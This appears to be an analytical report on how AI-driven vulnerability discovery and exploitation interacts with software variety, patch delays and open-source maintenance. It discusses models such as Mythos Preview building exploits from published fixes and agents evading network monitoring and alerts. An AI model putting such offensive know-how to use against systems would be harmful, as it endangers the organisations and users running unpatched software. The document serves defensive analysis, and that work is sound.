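AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent can therefore fail there any number of times. On a monitored network, each failure might end the attack, which changes how much variety helps the attacker.

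Suppose that an agent tries one flaw in each of a clinic's products and succeeds with probability s. Each failure has a chance a of alerting someone who shuts the agent out. The agent gets to make another attempt with probability r = (1 − s) × (1 − a), so its chance of breaking in somewhere among n products is

s × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 5% of the flaws tested with defences on. The table uses that rate, but its chances of an alert are invented.

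| Products tried | No alerts | 10% of failures cause an alert | 50% of failures cause an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 34% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% | 10% |

If nobody is monitoring a clinic that runs 30 software products, even an unreliable agent will probably get in. If half of the agent's failures cause an alert, the products after the first few add almost nothing to its chances. Good monitoring can therefore offset much of the danger of running many different products.

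It is uncertain how often agents trigger alerts in practice. Otto reports that Google's researchers found that the new automated tools leave obvious traces. But Italy's incident response team warns that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic, so defenders have to notice the pattern across them. The model also assumes that the agent makes one attempt at a time and that somebody responds before the next. Agents can make many attempts at once, and a small clinic may have nobody to read alerts over the weekend.

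## Uneven patching and the time attackers need

Many of the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 used flaws that already had fixes. An agent making such an attack only has to find a system whose owner is behind on updates, rather than discover a new flaw. A mix of old and new versions is therefore a danger even where everyone runs the same program.

Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* (2026) measured this spread on websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program written in the language PHP. In June 2026, Censys' scans of the public internet found about 316,500 WordPress sites that showed both their WordPress and PHP versions.

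| Version in use | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Newest WordPress (7.0) | 14% |
| WordPress 6.9 or newer | 31% |
| PHP with current patches | 30% |
| PHP 7.4, unsupported since November 2022 | Over 20% |

These sites are only about half a percent of the 59 million that Censys counted. Administrators who hide their version numbers may also be more careful about updates, so sites overall could be better patched than these.

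Owners often put off updates because they fear breaking the site, and jumping several PHP versions at once is harder than moving up one, so a site that falls behind tends to stay behind. Variety within a system makes this worse, because one add-on that fails on a newer PHP version can keep the whole site on the old one.

### What a fix gives away

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the code from before and after its fix. This is easy for open-source software, because the project publishes every change. Microsoft publishes only the finished program, so an attacker first has to turn machine code back into something readable. The security notice that comes with a fix also helps attackers, because it usually names the type of flaw.

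This used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Xiao and colleagues cite both figures as background to their June 2026 test of how much language models speed this up. For each of the 18 Firefox fixes, they gave the models the change, the name of the component, a severity rating and copies of the JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. They removed the maintainers' test for the flaw, which would have made the flaw easier to trigger. They also gave the models 21 Windows kernel fixes, without any source code. Claude Mythos Preview did best on both sets.

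| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox engine (18 fixes) | Windows kernel (21 fixes) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed the unfixed program | 14, in about 3 hours | 18, within 6 hours |
| Built a working exploit | 8, in about 12 hours | 8 |

The Windows exploits gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and the 18 crashes cost about $2,200.

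Weaker models could find the flaws but rarely exploit them. Claude Opus 4.8 used 15 of the 21 fixes to work out how to crash Windows, but it produced no Windows exploits and only two for Firefox.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview used 13 of those to cause crashes and gained full control through one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category. Microsoft bases the ratings on what human researchers can do, so an organisation that uses them to decide which fixes can wait may now be delaying fixes for flaws that AI can exploit.

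Updates reach devices much more slowly than Mythos Preview develops exploits. The model had its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, while the median wait for the release was 19 days. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the fix.

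The test left out several things a real attacker would have to do. It used Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, so the exploits did not have to get past the rest of the browser. Every Windows flaw required the attacker to already have an account on the machine. The researchers told the models which changes were security fixes, whereas someone watching Firefox's public code would have to pick these out from the ordinary changes. An outside attacker would also have to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which Anthropic turned off for the test.

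Even so, Firefox and Windows are hard to attack because they have large security teams and automatic updates, while most of a clinic's software has neither.

### Who loses when exploits come sooner

Faster exploit development affects some devices more than others. Suppose a clinic's laptops update themselves within a week of a fix, a technician updates the server once a month, and the ultrasound machine gets its updates at a yearly service. If fixes come out at random times, the average wait is half a week for the laptops, half a month for the server and half a year for the ultrasound machine. The table shows how many days, on average, each device is exposed to a working exploit.

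| Device | Exploit ready after 14 days | Exploit ready after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, updated within a week | 0 | 3 |
| Server, updated within a month | 4 | 15 |
| Ultrasound machine, updated within a year | 169 | 182 |

The laptops used to be safe and are now exposed for three days. The server's exposure more than triples. The ultrasound machine's exposure rises by only 8%, because it was already open to attack for most of the wait for a patch.

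The change for the ultrasound machine is in the price of an exploit. An exploit for a published flaw earns money only from systems that still have the flaw, so the number of users a product must have for an attacker to break even depends on the share who patch late. If an exploit costs $2,000 and the profit is $2 per victim, the attacker needs 1,000 unpatched systems. That takes a product with 10,000 users if 10% of them patch late, but only about 1,100 if 90% do. Of two equally rare products, the one whose owners patch more slowly therefore becomes a target first.

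### Fixes that stop on the way

Some owners patch late because the fix has not reached them. PHP, for example, is part of many devices with a web page for changing their settings. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria lists old home routers, storage boxes and company appliances among them. The owner of such a router, like the clinic with its ultrasound machine, has to wait for the manufacturer to supply the fix.

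Each extra company in the chain adds a delay and a chance that the fix goes no further. Suppose three companies in a row each take 30 days and each pass on 90% of the fixes they receive. The owner then waits 90 days and gets about 73% of the fixes. The University of Maryland's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* describes an analysis, carried out with Google Research, of more than 750,000 container images (ready-made packages for running a program in the cloud). Some fixes took weeks to travel down the chain, and others never arrived.

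A fix can fail to reach every supported version of a program, even within the project that wrote it. Many open-source projects support several versions at once, as *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) explains. Developers write the fix in the newest code and then have to backport it, or copy it to each older version still in use.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searched for fixes that developers had added to a project's main code but left out of its latest release. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says he found results "in the thousands", including serious flaws in popular projects. The maintainers usually knew that they were fixing a vulnerability, and the public note on the change often included the security advisory's number. But backporting, which means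 copying a fix into a released version, is mostly manual. Small teams put their time into new features, and some had set up an automatic process that they never used.

Someone who installs every release of such a project on the first day is still exposed, and both the flaw and its fix are public. Scanning for these gaps used to be very hard but is now easy for both maintainers and attackers. A raw count of the flaws overstates the danger, since many may be in code that an attacker can't reach, as was the case for most of the scanner alerts that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand.

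### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of websites, so a single flaw in it can expose many sites at once. In 2024 researchers found several bugs that nobody could exploit at the time, and the maintainers left them unfixed. Two years later the security company Calif, working with AI, built working exploits. The PHP Foundation got fixes for the pair of flaws, known as PHP2Shell, to the largest web hosting companies before publishing them on 21 October (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*).

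The flaws did not stay completely secret. The first attempts to use them came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and mass attempts began soon after publication. Most failed at first. On 22 October Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported millions of attempts, though German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. By 27 October the US agency CISA and outside researchers had confirmed successful attacks (Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*).

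This case is a useful check on the laboratory results because a published fix for one of the most valuable targets on the internet did not give most attackers a working exploit within hours. Sanabria judged in the second week that none of the publicly available exploits worked. But these flaws were unusually difficult to exploit, and Whittaker thinks the world got lucky.

Concentration helped the defenders here. Because a few companies host a large share of all websites, a small group of people could protect many sites before the flaws became public. Telling thousands of clinics that run their own servers would have leaked the secret.

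Sites run many different versions of PHP, and the official fix did not cover all of them. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists official fixes for PHP 8.2 to 8.5 and none for 8.1 or older. That excludes PHP 7.4, the most common version on the WordPress sites that Censys examined in June. Owners of sites on the older versions have to move to a newer PHP, which could break the site, or find someone else to supply a fix.

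### Patching speed in the field

Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, so they provide little evidence about models that came later.

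The security company Qualys supplied some of the patching data. It tracked flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used, and counted each flaw on each machine as one instance (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The last row of the table is calculated from the other two rows.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 296 million | 527 million |
| Still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
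| Closed by day 28 | 216 million | 343 million |

Organisations closed almost 60% more instances within 28 days than the year before but still fell further behind. About 9% of the 2025 instances, or 47 million, had no prospect of closing soon. Abbasi recommends automating patching, and Qualys sells tools that do this. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but that would not affect the share still open in the same way, and that share rose.

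Old flaws can remain unpatched for a long time. Orca Security found that 46% of organisations were still exposed to Log4Shell years after its disclosure, although one forgotten server may be enough for an organisation to be counted.

Attackers have become faster. Google's threat researchers found that in 2018 the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the release of a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the average at −7 days, meaning that attacks began a week before the fix.

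Prompt patching is still useful when the average is negative, because the average mixes zero-days with N-days. If attackers use one flaw 30 days before its fix and another 16 days after, the average is −7, but an organisation that patches within two weeks avoids the second attack. Attackers can also exploit the same flaw both before and after its fix. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint Server through a zero-day in 2025, and three more used it after the fix came out. The average also leaves out the many flaws that nobody attacks.

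### Organisations that adopt defences late

Many late patches occur at organisations that are late with every kind of defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, an August 2025 paper by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, calls them "trailing-edge organizations". It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

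Murphy and Stone are replying to a more hopeful argument. In a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, extra spending on both sides first helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Past a certain point it helps the defender, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a defender with enough resources can find them all. AI might push both sides towards that point. Murphy and Stone object that defenders benefit only if they spend the money, and most firms tend to do so after an attack has hurt them.

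They also argue that catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough. A firm that cuts its patching time from two months to two weeks would have patched well before WannaCry, but if an exploit takes 12 hours to build, the firm would still be exposed for more than 13 days.

The survey asked about policies, and a firm without a written policy may still have automatic updates turned on. A small clinic that rents its email and records system from a large provider gets that provider's patches without having to decide anything. The paper's argument applies best to firms with old or custom systems that nobody else maintains. These firms also have the most unusual software.

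Some delay is deliberate, because waiting before installing a new package protects against malicious releases. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use third-party libraries within a day of release. An organisation that is too slow to apply security fixes can still install new packages too soon.

### When the fix does the damage

Patching quickly also has drawbacks. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) reports that governments and companies worked through the night to install the PHP fixes. But one fix was incomplete, and everyone who had rushed to patch in October had to update again after a release on 19 November repaired it along with other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

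Two days earlier, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information had gone offline. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP patching.

The agency's outage was one of several that month. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, also covers failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but that was a separate event.)

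Only the NSA's outage has reportedly been linked to urgent security patching. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan a software bug, while Microsoft's defect came from a change it had begun installing months earlier. The month's outages are therefore weak evidence that AI-driven patching is causing widespread failures. Still, former security officials expect the pressure to fix flaws quickly to raise the risk of downtime, according to *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

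Whether to test a fix before installing it depends on the system. Suppose that an untested fix has a 2% chance of breaking something and a week of testing cuts this to 0.5%. If a break-in does 30 times as much harm as a breakdown, the week of testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A clinic's booking website may well face a higher risk than that once attackers have an exploit, so the clinic should patch it at once. An ultrasound machine on a closed network probably doesn't, so its fix can wait for a test. Sanabria gave similar advice about PHP2Shell, putting websites open to the internet first and treating devices as low risk if strangers could not reach them.

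Variety makes patching harder. A clinic with 30 products, each updated monthly, installs 360 updates a year. If each update has a 0.5% chance of breaking something, even after testing, the clinic can expect about two breakdowns a year. With five products, it would expect about one every three years. But if every clinic used the same five products, one bad update could stop them all, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

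## Finding and fixing flaws with AI across many projects

Somebody has to find a flaw and write a fix before a clinic can install it, and defenders can use the same models as attackers to do this work. The argument against variety is that attackers' agents can search every program, while only programs with attentive owners get repaired. The results of several large searches now give some idea of how widely programs get repaired.

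### Automatic repair in a contest

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, and together the systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

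The systems therefore fixed about 80% of the planted flaws they found. But the contest judged patches by automated checks, such as whether the program still passed its tests. In a real project, a maintainer also has to decide whether the flaw matters, check that the fix suits the rest of the code, and release it.

### From candidate to patch

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source organisations use its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Outsiders can't see most of what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. But Anthropic itself also searches open-source software and publishes a running count. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November, covering a year of searches by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

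| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model produces. Anthropic passes candidates to six security firms, which reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for unreviewed findings.

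The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious. The 94% can also include flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer will not want to fix.

Human review is the main limit on this process. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported totals of over 29,000 candidate flaws and about 6,000 reviews. Less than a month later, the totals had grown by almost 9,000 candidates but only about 400 reviews. At 400 reviews a month, the firms would need more than six years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing else.

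Reporting is slow too. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had reported. Some of these were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many were real flaws that had yet to be reported.

### Two counts of the fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents these results as a failure. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts 217 fixes instead of 629.

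The 629 are reported flaws for which a patch has appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report, while the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger lists a coded fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats the 217 as part of the 629. The reason for the gap is unclear, since the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed". The ledger may lag behind, because it names the project and the flaw only when the period for private disclosure ends.

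The figure of 629 is probably the better measure of repair, although it may include flaws that maintainers would have fixed anyway. It also doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

Maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12%. VulnCheck gets a rate of 0.6% by comparing its count of 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, including those that nobody has reported to maintainers. Many of the reports were probably recent, since the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November. Still, VulnCheck found only 15 more entries marked "fixed" over those eight weeks, which suggests that repair is falling behind even if the ledger is updated slowly.

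Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as an entry for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise in duplicates from two to 1,670 is therefore evidence of wasted effort. VulnCheck also takes it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but the duplicates don't show that.

Another criticism is that attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless. VulnCheck found that attackers used about 1% of 2025's vulnerabilities that year, and at that rate they would use about four of an ordinary set of 442. Defenders also look for flaws to fix them before attackers use them, and flaws fixed this way should attract fewer attacks.

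### What maintainers do with the reports

curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, is part of billions of devices. Its experience helps explain why so many reports do not lead to a patched vulnerability. In May 2026 Mythos examined 178,000 lines of its code, as Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, and his colleagues spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed flaws and accepted one, of low severity. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that experts disagreed about whether this reflected badly on the model or well on curl.

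curl did have a more serious flaw. In September an Anthropic researcher reported one that could let a malicious server take control of a program uploading a file to it, although an attack was unlikely to succeed. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated as high severity. The team confirmed it within hours and released a fix on 14 October, two weeks earlier than it had planned to release the next version.

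In November, curl received 45 more reports from OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic sends findings to maintainers without human review. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts on the reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

VulnCheck had cited an interim count in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The final share was higher, at 40 of 45. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so most of the rejected ones were still useful. Stenberg thinks the reports are high in quality but too often label bugs as vulnerabilities. His team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The one report that was completely wrong proposed a change that would have introduced the flaw it described.

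An earlier test of the scanner seems to contradict curl's results, but it covered only findings of high or critical severity, while the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects. They accepted 85 under Anthropic's rules for disclosure, found that 11 were real but duplicates, and rejected one. The testers and the curl team may also have had different standards, since a tester can confirm that a program misbehaves, but its maintainers know better whether anyone would use it that way.

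### Too many good reports

Until recently, many AI-written reports described flaws that did not exist. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, notes that curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026 because so many were bad. Stenberg says the bad reports had almost disappeared by spring. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that AI reports from 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that those from Anthropic are now as good as reports written by people and sometimes better.

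Maintainers now struggle with the volume. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. A team that can handle 40 a month would have kept up easily before but would now fall behind by 30 every month.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Maintainers have to spend time recognising each duplicate, even though it requires no new fix.

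curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July so that its maintainers could recover. Stenberg says they felt relieved almost at once and that he knew of no harm to users, though it was too early to be sure. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public. More people can then help with checking and repair, but attackers can also read about these flaws before a release fixes them. The patch gap therefore opens earlier for minor flaws, so that the team has more time for serious ones.

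Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that possible flaws are now easy to find and the scarce skill is judging which are real. He thinks attackers probably have the same difficulty. That is true up to a point, but an attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works, and doesn't need to preserve the program's other functions or explain the finding to anyone.

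### The cost of a finished fix

Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of searching from the cost of everything that follows. In a simplified form of their model, the cost of one accepted fix is

(searching + checking + preparing fixes + review and release) ÷ number of real flaws

Here is an invented example with 1,000 candidates, of which 500 are real. People's time costs $100 an hour.

| Step | Total cost |
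|---|---|
| Searching, at $20 per candidate | $20,000 |
| Checking, two hours per candidate | $200,000 |
| Preparing a fix, three hours per real flaw | $150,000 |
| Review and release, four hours per real flaw | $200,000 |

Each fix costs $1,140. If searching were free, the cost would fall to $1,100. If AI could also check the candidate flaws and prepare the fixes at no cost, it would fall to $400, all for review and release. The 2,000 hours of review and release are about a year's work for one person.

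Variety can help here because different projects have different maintainers. The 500 flaws would be a year's work for one program's team, but if they were spread evenly across 100 programs with one maintainer each, each maintainer would have 20 hours of work. Anthropic's 5,087 reports average only seven or eight per project, although the maintainers of a popular project also receive reports from many other people.

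Even a few reports can be too many for a project with no spare time, but sending fewer reports can also lead to more of the flaws being fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, an average of eight each, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen attributes this to checking every finding and including proof before reporting it. The projects may also have been more willing or better able to respond than the 680 that heard from Anthropic, or had more time.

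### Firefox and Perfetto

Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser is the clearest large-scale success. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. A later search with Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, including 180 high-severity ones. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources.

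In one month, Mozilla fixed two-thirds as many bugs as Anthropic could count as fixed across all the projects it had contacted over a year. The comparison is rough, because Mozilla's total includes bugs that it found without AI. But Mozilla has paid engineers and had built its AI search into its existing system for testing programs, removing duplicates, checking patches and preparing releases. The people who ran the search could also pass bugs to colleagues whose job was to fix them.

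A less prominent project can do well under similar conditions. Perfetto is a set of tools for recording and studying how programs perform. In *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning*, one of its maintainers describes scans of its trace processor, a component that reads recordings and that security researchers had mostly ignored. A central team at Google ran the scans and sent 21 reports, of which 17 described real problems, and the maintainers fixed them all.

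Most of the fixes were simple. In ten cases, the program failed to check that data fitted the space available for it. A coding agent could turn a report of such a flaw into a change of 10 to 20 lines in about ten minutes, and the maintainer then read every line. A few reports revealed deeper design faults, which took more work to fix. One of them led the maintainer to make a repair he had put off for almost a year.

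Perfetto's trace processor is good evidence that AI can improve software that experts had neglected, but not that it will do so everywhere. The maintainer points out that he is paid to look after it, that another team ran the search, and that somebody had probably filtered out the worst reports first. OpenEMR's maintainers fixed dozens of flaws within a few months, but they also had outside help searching for them. Many small projects have neither a paid maintainer nor a security team to search for flaws.

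### Help for projects that cannot keep up

Companies and governments have started several programmes to speed up repair. Poireault counts at least five from the private sector, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Athena from the software security company Chainguard, and Akrites from the Linux Foundation. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is to become a central office for receiving reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and patching them. Businesses as well as volunteers need help with repairs. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, says banks have used advanced models to find flaws that they are not equipped to fix.

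Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in basic Java libraries by October. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to the project.

Lightwell can also repair old versions. Under its premium service, a customer reports a flaw in the exact version it runs. Red Hat assesses the flaw, writes a fix for that version, consults the project that maintains the software, and supplies a finished, digitally signed program. The customer doesn't have to move to a newer version that might break something else. This addresses the missing backports described earlier and weakens the claim that repair can't keep up with the number of versions in use. But the premium service is for selected business customers, which are unlikely to include a clinic with an unsupported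 records system. The early adopters are large financial companies such as JPMorganChase and Visa.

Anthropic's scanner is free, but it also favours well-established software. It gives priority to projects that have many users, process data from strangers or matter to critical infrastructure, and it is meant for teams that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). This is sensible, since more reports would do little to help a team that can't answer the ones it has, but it also means that the projects least able to fix flaws get the least help from the scanner.

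Money could help some projects. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. At the hypothetical price of $1,140 per fix, that would pay for about 31,000 fixes. It would help abandoned packages less, because someone with permission would still have to publish each fix.

Concentrating on popular projects can make sense because less popular ones use their code. A fix to a component like PostCSS can help thousands of obscure packages once they adopt it, but it doesn't fix flaws in the code that those packages' own developers wrote.

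### Can a program run out of flaws?

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, expects the security gap between software projects to grow. ISRG (2026) suggests that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, while most others would become trivial to attack. It also expects AI to help projects with moderate resources catch up with the richest, as Firefox has been doing with Chrome.

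The 95% is a guess, and nobody knows how many flaws Firefox or any other large program had to begin with. The forecast also depends on a program having a limited number of flaws, so that each fix leaves one fewer. ISRG accepts that new code, including the fixes, can add more.

If a program has 200 flaws, its team finds and fixes a fifth of the remaining ones every month, and new code adds two a month, it will have about 23 flaws after a year. The number eventually settles at ten, when the team fixes two flaws a month and new code adds two. This is a 95% reduction, but it lasts only while the team keeps searching. If the team fixes only 2% a month, the program still has about 178 flaws after a year. If nobody searches, it has 224.

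Perfetto's experience fits the hopeful version of this calculation. Reports rose to several a week in late April and fell to at most two a week after mid-May. The scans seemed to move from one part of the code to the next and rarely returned. The 17 problems had built up over nine years, and the maintainer expects new code to add flaws more slowly than the scans remove them. However, he does not know whether later models will find more complicated flaws in the same files.

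Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than Opus 4.6 had, although the second search may also have been larger. This suggests that a better model might still find flaws after a weaker one has found all it can.

curl's record also counts against the idea that one quiet search means a program is nearly clean. After the May scan found a single flaw, the September report revealed a much worse one. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg. Its code changes quickly too, with more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks that autumn.

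A project could come close to running out of serious flaws while the number of reports stayed high. Stenberg complains that AI models keep finding strange combinations of curl's options that cause trouble but nobody is likely to use. Those combinations are almost endless. Flaws that let a stranger take over a machine are much rarer, and the November scan of curl reported none.

### When attackers and defenders both search

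Defenders need to remove only the flaws that attackers would otherwise find and use. When searching for flaws took skilled people a long time, each side examined a small part of the world's software, and the two rarely found the same flaw. If both could search nearly everything, defenders would find most of the flaws that attackers find.

The benefit may come late. The table shows a hypothetical case of software with 1,000 flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently and each find the same share of the flaws, and defenders fix all the flaws they find.

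| Share each side finds | Found by attackers | Left after defenders' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | About 20 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | About 10 |

When both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers benefit at first. Even when each side finds 90% of the flaws, attackers have more flaws to use than when each found 2%. Defenders are better off than at the start only when both sides find more than 98%. The pattern is the same in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

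But attackers' and defenders' searches are probably not independent. The duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about suggest that people with the same tools tend to find the same flaws. If each side finds half of the 1,000 flaws and defenders have found 95% of the ones attackers know about, attackers are left with 25, instead of the 250 they would have if the searches were independent. A shared way of searching helps the defender here, although shared blind spots are dangerous when one model checks another's code.

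The overlap helps only if defenders search first, fix what they find and get the fixes installed. Firefox's developers can do all of this quickly. Volunteers with a six-month backlog may know about a flaw and still leave it open to attackers. Nothing offsets the attackers' gains in software that no defender searches. If such software has 1,000 flaws and attackers find half of them, they can use all 500.

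Flaws in obscure software can therefore be fixed, as they were in Perfetto and OpenEMR, but only where somebody is available to do the work. The clinic's door controller may have had nobody maintaining it for years. If its maker has closed and never published the code, a researcher who finds a flaw has nobody to report it to, while an attacker with a copy of the program can still use an agent to search it for flaws.

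## Shared platforms, custom code and safer languages

The owner of a program that nobody maintains can replace it or isolate it. Active maintainers would also benefit from having fewer flaws to repair. An organisation can move to fewer, better-defended products, replace outside components with small pieces of its own code, or choose languages and designs that prevent whole classes of flaws. These changes affect software variety in different ways.

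| Change | Variety between systems | Variety within a system | Version spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, shared products | Falls | Falls | Falls if the supplier installs updates |
| Custom code written by AI | Rises | Fewer outside components, more private ones | Falls for the components removed |
| Safer languages and designs | Little change | Little change | Little change |

### Fewer products, better defended

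A security audit costs about the same however many people use the program. Suppose an audit costs $200,000. A hundred clinics that share a records system can split the bill and pay $2,000 each. If each clinic has a different system, each must pay the full $200,000, and most will go without an audit.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, paid for an audit of this kind. It is replacing GNU coreutils, the basic programs that copy, list and delete files, with uutils, a rewrite in the Rust language. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that the security company Zellic found 113 issues in uutils between December 2025 and March 2026 and proposed 30 fixes. Coopersmith (2026) reports in *Security audit of rust-coreutils* that seven of the 73 issues from the first round were critical. Everyone who runs Ubuntu 26.04 benefits from the repairs without paying for an audit.

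Even a good audit covers only part of what people run. A commenter on the announcement counted 523 entries in the file that lists uutils' packages and asked whether anyone had audited them. The replies described a tool that records which packages a program contains, which helps find known flaws but not new ones.

Consolidation also makes each successful attack bigger, so the shared product has to be safer by enough to make up for it. Let p be the chance that attackers break a typical separate product in a given year, and q the chance that they break the shared one. Let c be how many times more each victim loses when everyone fails together than when one product's users fail alone. Sharing reduces the expected loss if

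p ÷ q > c

For the hundred clinics, p was 40% and q was 20%, so p ÷ q was 2. Sharing was worse when c was 3 and better when c was 1.5.

The next table applies the condition to a move from ten equally popular products, each with a 10% risk, to a single product. Ten times as many systems then fail together.

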